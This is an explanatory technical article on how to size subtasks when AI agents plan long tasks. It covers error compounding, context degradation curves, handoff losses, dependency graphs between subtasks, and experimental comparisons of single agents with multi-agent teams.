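# How AI Agents Should Choose the Size of Subtasks When Planning Long Tasks

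## What choosing a subtask size involves

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that carries out a task by acting, reading the result and acting again until it finishes. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where a tool may be a calculator, a search engine or a file system. Some agents now work on a single task for hours. Their developers have to decide whether an agent should do the whole task in one stretch or as a series of smaller subtasks, each with its own goal. The size of a subtask is the number of steps in it, where a step is one model call or action. Granularity is how finely a task is divided, and fewer steps per subtask means finer granularity.

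### A ledger of 100 transactions

Suppose an agent has to reconcile a ledger of 100 transactions. It starts from a balance of 50,000 and works through the transactions in order, calculating the new balance after each one. Each transaction is one step. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) gave ledgers like this to gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Deposits and withdrawals are easy, but releases are harder. A release returns money that an earlier entry put on hold, but it lists only that entry's number, so the agent needs the amount from three to twelve transactions back.

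The model's context is all the text available to it when it acts, which consists of the instructions, the earlier transactions, and its own earlier answers. Each transaction adds about 400 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so an agent that handles all the transactions in one pass has about 40,000 tokens in its context by the last entry.

The alternative is to divide. A planner, which is the model call that splits up the task, might cut the ledger into twenty runs of five transactions, and an executor then carries out each run. When one agent starts another to do a subtask in a fresh context, the second is a subagent. In the software that Anthropic supplies for its Claude models, a subagent normally begins with none of the parent's conversation. The parent passes it a written prompt, it passes back a final message, and whatever it read in between never reaches the parent. (The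 exception is a fork, which copies the whole conversation.)

A handoff is the point where one agent stops and the next starts from a note instead of the full history. For the ledger, Anchan and Sen asked for a note with the current balance, every open hold, and the number and amount of each of the last twelve transactions. If the note omits a hold, the next agent cannot know how much money to return.

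Let the number of steps in each subtask be m. If m = 1, a new agent handles each transaction, and the ledger is handed off 99 times. If m = 5, there are 20 runs and 19 handoffs. If m = 100, one agent handles all 100 transactions with no handoffs.

### Why cutting alone changes nothing

The usual argument for dividing long tasks starts from how errors compound. If a task needs N steps, all of which must be right, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, the task succeeds with probability p^N. An agent that is 99 per cent reliable per step completes the 100-step ledger with probability 0.99^100, or 0.366. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives 69 steps as the point where such an agent's chance of success falls below half.

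Splitting the 100 steps into runs of five does not by itself make the agent more likely to complete the ledger correctly. Each run of five transactions succeeds with probability 0.99^5, about 0.951, but all twenty runs must succeed, and the probability of that is 0.951^20, about 0.366, the same as for a single run of 100. In general, (p^m)^(N/m) = p^N, whatever m is.

Anchan and Sen prove the corresponding result for their own model of agents: if a step's chance of failure does not depend on how much text is in the context, no division at any size beats a single agent. In that case, handoffs can only lower the chance of success. If each note has a 98 per cent chance of carrying everything the next agent needs, dividing the ledger into runs of five transactions lowers its chance of success from 0.366 to about 0.25, and using a fresh agent for every transaction lowers it to about 0.05.

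The argument holds even if the steps differ in difficulty or depend on one another. The chance of completing a chain without error is always the chance that the first step is right, times the chance that the second is right given the first, and so on. Dividing the chain into subtasks doesn't change this product as long as it doesn't change any of the factors.

p^N describes real agents poorly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* treats it only as a baseline, since agents sometimes recover from an error and sometimes compound it. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant failure rate might explain how success falls as tasks get longer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) recounts that Ord has since dropped the idea because the failure rate seemed to decline as a task went on. The same paper shows that even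 this decline is hard to establish, because a curve that compares short tasks with long ones combines the effects of what happens during a task with those of differences between the tasks.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reaches a different result. Across 23,392 attempts by ten models, success fell faster than a constant error rate would predict. The paper's explanation is that agents persist in a mistake once they have made it. Part of its evidence is that one model, GLM-4.5 Air, stopped before finishing even the first subtask in 1 per cent of short tasks and 25 per cent of very long ones. That could equally mean that the long tasks were harder from the start. The difference matters for subtask size because a fresh agent may escape a mistake that persists in the context but would still face the same hard transactions.

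### Four ways in which size can matter

The result above assumes that context length doesn't affect errors, that notes preserve all the information, that nobody checks the work between subtasks, and that only success counts. If any of these assumptions is false, subtask size begins to matter.

If an agent makes more errors as its context fills, that is a reason to choose smaller subtasks. On the ledger task, Anchan and Sen's single agent got 2.7 per cent of steps wrong while its context was below 2,000 tokens and 71 per cent once it was above 36,000. This relation between context length and failure rate is called the context degradation curve. Anthropic calls the decline "context rot" and reports it in all models, though some degrade more gently than others. The slope also depends heavily on the task. When Anchan and Sen gave the same model separate arithmetic problems behind irrelevant padding,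 its rate of wrong answers rose only from 5.5 per cent with almost no padding to 6.0 per cent with about 63,000 tokens of it. An agent with a curve that flat gains nothing in this respect from smaller subtasks.

Information gets lost at handoffs, which favours larger subtasks because they need fewer handoffs. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test in which models build AI agents, the agent in charge described each coding job to a subagent in free text. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9 per cent), it had the name of a data field that the program needed but never passed it on. The true rate is probably higher, because the count excludes details that arrived after the subagent had written the code.

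In a long chain, these two effects oppose each other, and in the simplest model the best subtask size grows with the square root of the loss per handoff.

Checks favour small pieces again, and the arithmetic is striking. Go back to 99 per cent per step, and suppose that a perfect test finds every failed subtask and the agent gets one more try at it:

| Steps per subtask (m) | Chance the whole ledger is right | Average extra steps spent on retries |
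|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 63 |
| 10 | 0.91 | about 10 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 |

Checking small subtasks helps an agent catch an error before later work builds on it, and leaves less to redo. When each subtask is a single step, several agents can also vote on each answer. But a model that checks its own work may repeat the mistake, and many intermediate results can't be compared with anything. For example, if a bank prints a balance only at the close of each day, an agent can check a subtask that ends at closing time but not one that ends at noon. So checking is a reason to make subtasks smaller only as long as each one can still be tested.

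Small subtasks are also mostly cheaper and faster, but this advantage doesn't extend to the very smallest sizes. An agent that works straight through processes its whole context again at every step, so the total amount of reading grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. On ledgers of 100 transactions, the single agent processed 2.0 million input tokens per ledger, against 0.2 million for a chain of agents doing five transactions each. However, the notes add to the output. On ledgers of 20 transactions, the chain wrote 1,611 tokens and the single agent wrote 806. Every new agent also has to read the instructions again, which at m = 1 means reading them for every transaction.

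Subtasks that do not depend on one another can run in parallel, so the job takes only as long as the slowest one. Ten separate accounts could be processed this way, but the entries in the ledger cannot, because each balance depends on the one before.

In Anchan and Sen's experiment, the context effect was by far the largest of these. With five transactions per agent and no checks, the chain reached exactly the right final balance on 10 of 100 long ledgers, while the single agent did so on none. Ten per cent is still low accuracy, and the experiment used one small model, so the result is better evidence that subtask size matters than that five transactions is the right size.

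### Size, number of agents and timing of the plan

Choosing how large to make subtasks is separate from choosing how many agents to use and when to plan, though people who argue about "multi-agent systems" often conflate these decisions.

A single agent can work in small pieces by clearing its context after every five transactions and continuing from its own note. Anchan and Sen count this as a divided system because it avoids the same long context and requires the same handoffs. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does something similar called compaction. When the conversation nears the context limit, the model summarises it and continues from the summary. Conversely, if ten agents each reconcile the entire ledger and then compare answers, each agent has m = 100.

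The number of agents running at once is also a poor guide to subtask size. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) counted the subagents that coding agents started when they were free to choose. OpenAI's Codex generally ran only a few at a time, with average peaks of 1.21 to 3.00, partly because the main agent did some of the programming itself. Kimi Code could launch a large batch together and still start fewer in total.

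The most extravagant recent case is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI published the solution in September 2026. According to its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked at once, could message one another, and found the answer about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and roughly 130 billion tokens of output. Output across all the problems OpenAI tried in the same effort was about 300 billion tokens. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, priced that total at $15 million at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model.

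OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the size of the subtasks, and we can't infer it from the use of ten thousand agents. If that one group produced all 130 billion tokens, each agent wrote about 13 million on average, more than 300 times the text of the whole ledger.

When to set the boundaries is a separate choice. A planner can fix all nineteen in the ledger before the first step, or choose each one after seeing how the last run went, and arrive at runs of five either way. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of work on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) argue that the timing should depend on how predictable the environment is. A ledger has a known length and a fixed order, so a plan made at the start will still hold at the end, whereas a plan for finding a software bug may not.

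Who divides the task also matters. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* that a division people design in advance is stable but rigid, while a model that divides the task as it works can adapt but may skip a necessary subtask or add a pointless one. Many systems combine the two approaches. The system in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) has five fixed stages, and within each stage the main agent creates smaller tasks for new subagents.

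### Where the evidence comes from

Three bodies of work bear on subtask size, and they differ in how directly they apply to today's agents.

Experiments with language-model agents provide the most direct evidence, because they can vary m and count the failures, as Anchan and Sen did. But the results are specific to the model, the task and the software around the model. Chen and colleagues stress that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in better software. A size that suited a small model in 2026 may be far too small for its successor.

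Hierarchical reinforcement learning predates agents built on large language models. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and in the hierarchical kind it learns at more than one level. It may choose a course of action lasting several steps as a single decision (an "option"), or a manager may set goals for workers, an arrangement that Chen and colleagues describe as the ancestor of the planner and executor. This research can show what happens when an agent learns for itself how long a subtask should last, over far more attempts than would be practical with a large language model. But its classic agents did not read a growing text or write notes to one another, so it cannot provide the failure rates or handoff losses that a designer needs now.

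Amplification, a method from research on supervising AI, answers or judges a hard question by dividing it into parts that a person can handle with help from models. Experiments with this method can show whether people spot an error when they see only one part, and whether some questions can't be divided at all. But they measure the limits of the person checking, and a part small enough for a person to check may be much smaller than the part a model does best.

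## Deciding whether to divide a task, and where to cut

How much an agent loses when a planner divides its task depends on how the parts of the task are connected. The ledger of 100 transactions is one long chain, so wherever the planner cuts it, the balance must carry over to the next subtask. Most tasks are less uniform, and the agent loses very little when the planner separates parts that don't depend on each other.

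### Reading the structure of a task

A designer can find the connections by listing the parts of the task and writing next to each one what it needs and where that comes from. The result is a dependency graph, in which an arrow runs from each part to every part that uses its result. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, worked with a graph small enough to set out in full. An agent receives an invoice, often for a sale across a border, and has to determine the value added tax (VAT). That takes five decisions:

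| Decision | Needs the result of |
|---|---|
| Classify each item on the invoice | nothing but the invoice |
| Determine which country's VAT applies | classification |
| Look up the rate | classification, country |
| Check for an exemption | classification, country |
| Decide on the reverse charge | all four other decisions |

Under a reverse charge, the customer, not the supplier, accounts for the tax. Each decision is one step here, and the decisions one worker handles form a subtask.

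Two parts can run at the same time if no path of arrows leads from one to the other. In this graph, that is true only of the rate and the exemption. The longest path has four decisions, so even unlimited workers could only cut the time from five decisions to four. In practice, extra workers slowed the job down. The median case took 12.1 seconds with one worker and 18.4 with five.

The graph also shows how much information has to cross each possible cut. Two results cross a cut made after the country decision, and four cross one made just before the reverse charge. The count also has to include anything a later worker needs from the original input, which is easy to forget because that arrow doesn't start at another decision. The first version of Santos's experiment didn't give the reverse-charge worker the invoice amounts it needs to calculate the tax. The worker received them only if an earlier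 worker happened to repeat them, and one arrangement failed every case that needed an amount. Santos corrected the specification and ran the main experiment again.

To see what a badly placed cut costs, suppose that two workers share two invoices, and that each result passing between them has a 98 per cent chance of arriving complete and correct:

| How the workers share the job | Results that cross | Chance that all arrive intact |
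|---|---|---|
| One invoice each | 0 | 1.00 |
| One decides classification and country for both invoices, the other does the rest | 4 | 0.92 |
| One makes the first four decisions for both, the other decides the reverse charges | 8 | 0.85 |

When two workers each have their own invoice, both can start at once, and a mistake on one invoice doesn't affect the other. If the work is instead cut in the middle, the second worker has to wait for the first and inherits any mistakes, usually without the material that would reveal them.

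Two parts of a task belong in one subtask when each needs the other's result. For example, a traveller can't set the dates of a trip without knowing the flights, or choose flights without knowing the dates. If two workers split these decisions, they would have to keep sending each other revisions.

Research on long documents has found the same trade-off. According to Anchan and Sen, Xu and colleagues split long inputs into chunks and distinguished errors caused by dependence between chunks from the confusion that grows with input length. Chunking helped when confusion grew fast enough and the dependence stayed manageable.

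### Moving the cuts while the work stays the same

Most comparisons of one agent with several also change the prompts, tools and budget. Santos kept the tools, model and format checks fixed and changed only how many workers shared the same five decisions. Ordinary code dispatched the work, so coordination used no model calls. Each arrangement processed 40 invented invoices five times, and a rule engine supplied the correct answers. A separate single agent did the whole job without the dispatching code.

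| Arrangement | Correct | Tokens per case | First error at country | First error at rate | First error at reverse charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided agent, no dispatcher | 75.5% | 11,899 | 30 | 0 | 19 |
| One worker | 72.0% | 11,317 | 23 | 0 | 33 |
| Two workers, cut after country | 83.0% | 14,590 | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| Three workers, cuts after classification and after country | 83.0% | 13,591 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
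| Five workers, one decision each | 77.0% | 15,845 | 6 | 1 | 39 |

The error columns are more informative than the scores. An agent given the whole job often went wrong early, at the country step. Dividing the job removed most of those errors, but with five workers the failures were concentrated in the last step, where one worker had to reconcile four results it had not produced. The two-worker and three-worker arrangements differ only in whether the same worker handles both classification and country. They scored the same, which suggests that where the main cut fell mattered more than the number of workers.

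The data support little more than that suggestion. None of Santos's four planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Two workers beat one by 11 points (95 per cent interval 1 to 21) and beat five by 6 points, with an interval that includes zero. When Santos gave the undivided agent a longer prompt with worked examples, bringing its token use close to that of two workers, it reached 76.5 per cent. That is 6.5 points below two workers, a gap that could also be due to chance. All of these results come from one inexpensive model and one simplified set of tax rules.

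A second experiment produced much larger differences. Santos replaced one decision in each case with a false one that was correctly formatted and cited a plausible but wrong rule. Accuracy fell from 72 to 40.5 per cent with one worker, from 83 to 34.5 with two or three, and from 77 to 31 with five. Later workers accepted as true any result that had passed the format check. The software eventually replaced the false result in about 78 per cent of cases, but by then other workers had used it or the replacement was wrong too. The undivided agent's accuracy fell only to 56 per cent, but the comparison is biased in its favour because Santos inserted the false result after it had finished all five decisions.

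A clear boundary with a fixed format makes it easier to pass on mistakes as well as correct results, and a format check does not prevent this.

### Giving each agent only what its subtask depends on

A planner can use the graph to decide what each agent sees. *Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that does this, called task-decoupled planning. A supervising model draws up the graph and releases each subtask when its prerequisites have finished. The agent assigned the subtask receives its description, the results of those prerequisites and a record of the agent's own actions, but nothing from other branches. If something goes wrong, the agent revises only its own plan. After each batch of subtasks, the supervisor checks the rest of the graph and can add new subtasks and rewrite or remove any that have not yet run.

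One test request was for a five-day trip from Colorado Springs to two cities in Illinois, on a budget of $1,900. The first subtask chose the cities. The flight and accommodation searches both depended on that choice but not on each other, so neither agent had to read the other's search results. When the flight agent found no return flight from Peoria on the planned day, it looked for other transport while the accommodation search continued. This repair took little work, but it kept Peoria in the itinerary, and an agent that could see the whole trip might have picked a different city.

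Dividing the task mainly reduced cost. Li and colleagues compared their system with ReAct, in which one agent alternates between reasoning and acting over a single growing history. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the divided system answered 73 per cent correctly and ReAct 72 per cent when both used DeepSeek-V3.2. With GPT-4o, the divided system answered 69 per cent correctly and ReAct 73 per cent. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school experiments, each method did better with one of the two models. Each test had only 100 cases, so these differences are too small to show which method performs better.

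The divided system scored better on both HotpotQA and ScienceWorld than Plan-and-Act, which revises a plan for the whole task when something goes wrong. It also produced fewer output tokens than Plan-and-Act, by about 82 per cent on HotpotQA and 70 to 75 per cent on ScienceWorld. Li and colleagues count only output tokens and give no such figures for ReAct, so the saving over a plain single agent is unknown.

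Their third benchmark, TravelPlanner, exposes a problem that the graph does not solve. The budget covers flights, hotels and meals together, so an agent working on only one of them can't tell whether the whole trip is affordable. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the divided system met 32.5 per cent of the individual hard requirements, such as the budget, against 15 per cent for ReAct. But it produced a plan that met every requirement in only one of 120 cases, and in none with GPT-4o. ReAct produced no such plan with either model, so dividing the task did not cause the failure.

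When subtasks share a limit, such as a travel budget, a planner can give each one a quota, say $600 for flights, or add a final subtask that checks all the prices against the budget and can send work back. A quota is simple but may rule out a good plan that pairs expensive flights with a cheap hotel.

### How much structure matters across tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on a much wider range of work. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, using five architectures:

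- a single agent
- independent agents, whose outputs the system simply joins together
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator (a coordinating agent) hands out work and reviews it
- a decentralised team, whose members debate with one another
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between members.

One model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. Prompts, tools and the total computing budget were the same throughout. The members of a team therefore had to share the budget that a single agent would have had to itself, and every message between them used some of it.

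| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8%, centralised | +57%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2%, decentralised | −35%, independent |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6%, decentralised | −11%, independent |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, centralised |
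| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

These are relative changes. On Finance Agent, the centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, and on PlanCraft the independent team lowered it from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent. The average effect of using a team across all six benchmarks was −0.3 per cent, which does not help predict the effect on a particular task.

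Kim and colleagues explained the two extremes by looking at what the agents had done. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three actions: it looked up the recipe, moved the stone into the grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. In Finance Agent, by contrast, one agent could read news and regulatory decisions, another could read company filings and a third could assess the effect on operations, and they needed little from one another until the end.

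Kim and colleagues scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1, and Finance Agent (0.41) and PlanCraft (0.42) were nearly equal, so difficulty doesn't explain the contrast. They attribute it to how much each step depends on earlier ones. That is plausible, but the two examples also differ in the size of their subtasks. The PlanCraft agents split a job of three actions three ways, while each finance agent had a whole line of research.

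#### The 45 per cent threshold

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce success once a single agent solved more than about 45 per cent of tasks. A better single agent leaves less room for improvement, but coordination still adds overhead. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the threshold correctly predicted whether adding agents would help for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

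The statistics behind it are weaker than the paper suggests. The effect depends on a regression term that combines single-agent success with the number of agents. That term is significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004), but when Kim and colleagues account for all 260 results coming from just six benchmarks, they class it among "directional patterns rather than confirmed effects". The simpler link between single-agent success and overall success still holds up, but it means little more than that tasks one agent finds easy are also easy for teams.

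The exact figure of 45 per cent is even less certain, because it comes from dividing one coefficient by another, and the numerator, 0.040, has a 95 per cent interval from −0.074 to 0.155. With six benchmarks, it is also hard to separate the effect of the threshold from that of task structure, since PlanCraft is sequential and above 45 per cent, while Finance Agent is divisible and below it. Workbench is above the threshold, yet the decentralised team still gained a little.

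#### Error amplification

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a centralised team whose orchestrator checks the work. These figures, which they call trace-level amplification, estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the record of each run. The number of failed tasks rose far less. Independent teams failed on 63.0 per cent of tasks and single agents on 53.4 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2.

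In the regression, error amplification did not significantly predict success, either alone (p = 0.66) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.33). Only its combination with single-agent success was significant in the basic analysis. Each architecture has a single amplification value for all six benchmarks, so the regression can't separate the effect of amplification from other differences between architectures. The 17.2 figure is weak evidence for any particular design, though checking the work before combining it is still sensible.

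The full regression explains a little over a third of the variation in success on held-out results (cross-validated R² of 0.373). A version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so measuring how the agents coordinate added almost nothing. The full regression picked the best architecture for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, but these came from the same six benchmarks used to fit it. It predicts success rates poorly on a benchmark it was not fitted to.

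Kim and colleagues compared ways of organising agents but never varied the number of steps each agent received, so their results don't directly show how large a subtask should be. Their runs were also short, averaging 7.2 turns for a single agent, and probably left little room for the main benefit of division, which is a fresh context late in a long task. The results are good evidence against splitting a short sequential job among several agents, but they don't show how to handle one with several hundred steps.

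### What an executor must already be able to do

Even a well-placed cut helps only if the executor can do the subtask it receives. The clearest evidence comes from *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an audit of six frameworks that design teams of agents automatically. It compared them with a single model that answers five times and takes the majority answer. On most of the standard benchmarks, the single model did as well or better, often for less than a tenth of the cost.

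That might only mean that the benchmarks didn't suit teams, so Jwalapuram and colleagues built one that should suit them. Each of its 588 problems contains a month of share prices for several companies and a list of trades by two to six investors. The model must find the dates on which each investor could have reached a given profit or loss, then name the investor with the earliest or latest such date. The calculations for different investors are independent until the final comparison, so the graph has wide, separate branches.

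The researchers then divided the task by hand. One agent reads the problem and lists the investors and targets. For each investor, another agent finds the relevant trades and prices, and a third calculates the profit from those extracts alone. Python code starts the branches in parallel and makes the final comparison.

| Model | Majority of five answers | Expert's division | Best automated framework |
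|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.0% | 96.5% | 63.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 36.1% | 32.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | 22.6% | no significant gain |

The expert's division cost about a sixth more than the baseline with GPT-5, but only about a third of the baseline's cost with GPT-OSS. No automated framework gained more than 6.6 points on this task, and the three significant gains cost from 1.9 to 5 times as much as the baseline. Some frameworks made performance much worse. ADAS, for example, brought GPT-5 down to 20.2 per cent.

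Many of the automated teams hardly divided the work. Of 14 final designs from the AFlow framework, seven ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers, which is nearly the same as the baseline. In another framework, DyLAN, agents running on GPT-5 with different job titles agreed at once in over 90 per cent of cases. These teams' poor results are therefore better evidence against software that adds agents without first finding the task's branches than against dividing the work.

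The jump to 96.5 also has more than one cause. The expert's version used code for the final comparison and all the coordination, while the baseline had no code. It is unclear how much the expert's version gained from shorter contexts, because Jwalapuram and colleagues estimate the average problem at about 4,300 tokens in one place and describe a text of over 50,000 in another. The experiment does show that a strong model can fail at a whole task and succeed at nearly every part of it. It is also a counterexample to the 45 per cent threshold, since GPT-5 scored well above that figure on its own and still gained almost 40 points.

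GPT-4o got the same division and gained only half a point, because it kept making retrieval and arithmetic mistakes inside the subtasks. Jwalapuram and colleagues conclude that there is a "competency floor" below which a team doesn't help. The floor is high because an error in one subtask can spoil the whole answer. A problem has about four investors on average. By a rough calculation, if one wrong calculation always spoiled the answer, a score of 96.5 per cent would require each investor's branch to be right about 99 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS's score of 36.1 per cent would correspond to about 78 per cent per branch, and GPT-4o's 22.6 per cent to about 69 per cent. The true figures for the weaker models are probably lower, because a wrong branch sometimes still leaves the right winner. An executor that gets a subtask right seven times out of ten looks useful in isolation, but at that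 rate an answer that depends on four subtasks will usually contain an error.

A designer can test whether a long context is causing the failures by giving the executor one subtask with correct inputs and nothing else in its context. If it still fails, the long context was not the problem, and moving the cut elsewhere won't help. Dividing that subtask further may help, but only if the model can do the smaller parts. Otherwise the subtask needs a better model or a program. A program is the better choice for copying figures out of a regular table and subtracting them, for example. Whether a division works also depends on the model. One that was useless with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, worked almost perfectly with GPT-5, and a later model may not need the division at all.

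### Questions to settle before dividing

The order of these questions matters, because the early ones are cheap to answer and can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Does one agent already do the whole task well enough? Run it on a realistic sample, including the longest cases. If it does, leave the task whole. A success rate above 45 per cent is a reason to doubt that a team will help, but it doesn't settle the matter.

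2. Where does it first go wrong? Find the earliest wrong step in each failed run. If errors gather late in long runs, the growing context may be to blame. If they gather at one step regardless of length, look at that step.

3. Can the model do the failing step with correct inputs and an otherwise empty context? If not, make that step easier or use a stronger model before dividing anything else.

4. Could ordinary code do part of the work? Lookups in regular tables, arithmetic and final comparisons are good candidates. Give the single agent the same code, or any later comparison will credit the division with what the code achieved.

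5. Which parts have no path of arrows between them? Cut there first. If there are none, as in the ledger, more workers will not save time, and the only reasons left to divide are fresh contexts, lower cost and the chance to check results.

6. Within each branch, where is the least to pass on? Write out the note that the next agent would need, including anything from the original input. The ledger's note is shorter at a point where no money is on hold, for example. Keep parts that need each other's results together, and be wary of isolating a step that has to reconcile many earlier ones. If nobody can write a complete note at any point, keep the branch whole.

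7. Which requirements apply to several subtasks at once? Give each of them to an agent that sees all the relevant results, or split it into quotas.

8. Does the divided version beat the single agent with the same tools and total budget? This takes more cases than people tend to run. Santos estimates that confirming differences like those in the VAT experiment would need about 90 cases, more than twice as many as it had.

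## Measuring how far one agent can work before errors mount

A designer who suspects that a growing context is causing an agent's mistakes can check by measuring the context degradation curve. The curve is easy to measure, but the result depends heavily on what counts as a failure and what fills the context.

### Taking the measurement

Before the first run, the designer fixes the model and its settings, the maximum number of tokens it may write per step, including reasoning, and a rule for what counts as a failed step. The agent does the real task from start to finish in one context, without summarizing or restarting. At every step, the software logs the context length and whether the step failed. The designer then sorts the steps into bins by context length, such as 0 to 2,000 tokens and 2,000 to 4,000, and plots the share of failed steps in each bin as one point on the curve.

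The rule should grade each step separately from earlier mistakes. In the ledger, an agent that gets transaction 12 wrong will usually report a wrong balance from then on, even if it never makes another mistake. Anchan and Sen therefore graded the change in the balance. If transaction 13 is a deposit of 200, the step is right when the reported balance rises by 200, even if the previous balance was wrong. Had they graded the balance itself, the curve would have risen with length for almost any agent that ever makes a mistake.

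The measurement also needs enough runs to tell similar failure rates apart. By the usual formula, distinguishing 5 per cent from 10 per cent takes about 430 steps at each length, but in practice it takes more because steps in the same run tend to fail together. This is still cheap with a small model. The whole ledger experiment, which measured much more than the curve, took 40,600 model calls and 27 minutes, and cost about ten dollars.

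### Wrong answers and missing answers

Anchan and Sen's padded test shows how much the definition of failure matters. They gave gpt-oss-20b 100 arithmetic word problems, each with six operations and a whole-number answer. They preceded each problem with up to 63,000 tokens of prose that contained no digits and was presented as material from earlier in the session. At the very top of the prompt, they instructed the model to end with a line stating the answer in a fixed form. The model attempted the same 100 problems twice at each of five lengths, so problem difficulty can't explain any difference between lengths.

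| Tokens in context | Wrong number | Answer line missing | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% | 29.5% |

As the task gets longer, the failure rate rises more than fivefold if a missing answer line counts as a failure, but it stays flat if only wrong numbers count, which would give a designer no reason to divide the task. At the greatest length, 51 of the 200 responses lacked the line, and 47 of those 51 still had the right number. The model could do the arithmetic but no longer followed an instruction given 63,000 tokens earlier.

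The right definition of failure depends on how the answer will be used. A missing line is a failure if a program has to read the answer, but probably not if a person will. The grading program can also introduce errors. When Anchan and Sen tried a cruder grader that took the last whole number in a response as the answer, it sometimes picked up a remainder instead, which produced yet another curve.

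The remedy depends on what causes the failures. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the instruction next to the question would flatten the curve. They didn't test this, but it adds only one line to the prompt, so a designer should try it before building a system of subagents.

Even the column that looks flat is consistent with a change of about four percentage points in either direction over the whole range. A change of that size would matter in a long chain, because an agent that fails 5.5 per cent of steps completes twenty steps without error 32 per cent of the time, while one that fails 9.5 per cent does so only 14 per cent of the time.

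### The curve on the ledger

The same model's failure rate rose steeply on the ledger. Anchan and Sen had it work through 100 ledgers at each of three lengths (20, 50 and 100 transactions), or 17,000 steps in total. Besides the deposits, withdrawals, holds and releases, these ledgers contain percentage fees and reversals. A reversal undoes an earlier entry and identifies it only by number. The model could write at most 512 tokens per step.

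| Tokens in context | All steps that failed | Leaving out fees | Leaving out fees and answers that hit the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2,000 | 2.7% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 7.1% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 8,000 to 10,000 | 11.2% | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| 13,000 to 16,000 | 18.5% | 12.9% | 10.4% |
| 20,000 to 25,000 | 29.4% | 22.7% | 17.4% |
| 30,000 to 36,000 | 59.8% | 54.8% | 45.2% |
| 36,000 to 45,000 | 70.7% | 68.2% | 59.9% |

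Fees distort the first column of results because each fee is a percentage of the current balance. If the balance is wrong, the fee will be wrong even if the agent calculates it correctly. The distortion is easiest to see in runs where a fresh agent took over every five transactions, which kept the context short. Even so, the agents got 7 per cent of fees wrong in the first ten transactions and 72 per cent wrong after the fiftieth. When the preceding balance was right, only 3 of 55 later fees were wrong.

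The token limit also accounts for some of the rise. The model wrote about 20 tokens of reasoning per step when the context was below 4,000 tokens and 153 when it was above 30,000, and 5.1 per cent of its answers hit the limit. The last column excludes those answers, and most of the rise remains.

The failure rate at the start is also a little lower because the early steps are easier. Releases and reversals refer to an entry at least three transactions back, so the first three transactions can't include any, and the bin below 2,000 tokens covers only the first four. Part of the early rise must therefore come from harder steps rather than longer context. By the thirteenth transaction, at about 5,400 tokens, an entry can refer back the full twelve places and the mix of transactions should be roughly steady, so the rise from about 7 per cent to 71 per cent after that needs another explanation.

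The most likely explanation is that the agent could ignore the padding but has to use the ledger entries in its context. Every ledger step depends on the latest balance, and some also depend on an amount listed among dozens of similar entries. The two tests also used different token limits and different services to run the model, so the relevance of the context may not explain the whole gap.

The chance that an agent completes a run without error can be estimated by multiplying its chances of success at each step, using the curve's failure rate for the context length at that step. Leaving out fees, this calculation gives the single agent a 46 per cent chance of success on ledgers of 20 transactions, 1 per cent on 50 and almost none on 100. The observed success rates were 50, 6 and 0 per cent. The slight underestimates for 20 and 50 transactions would be expected if failures cluster on a few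 hard ledgers. If the agent had kept its initial failure rate of 2.1 per cent throughout, it would have got about 15 per cent of the longest ledgers right.

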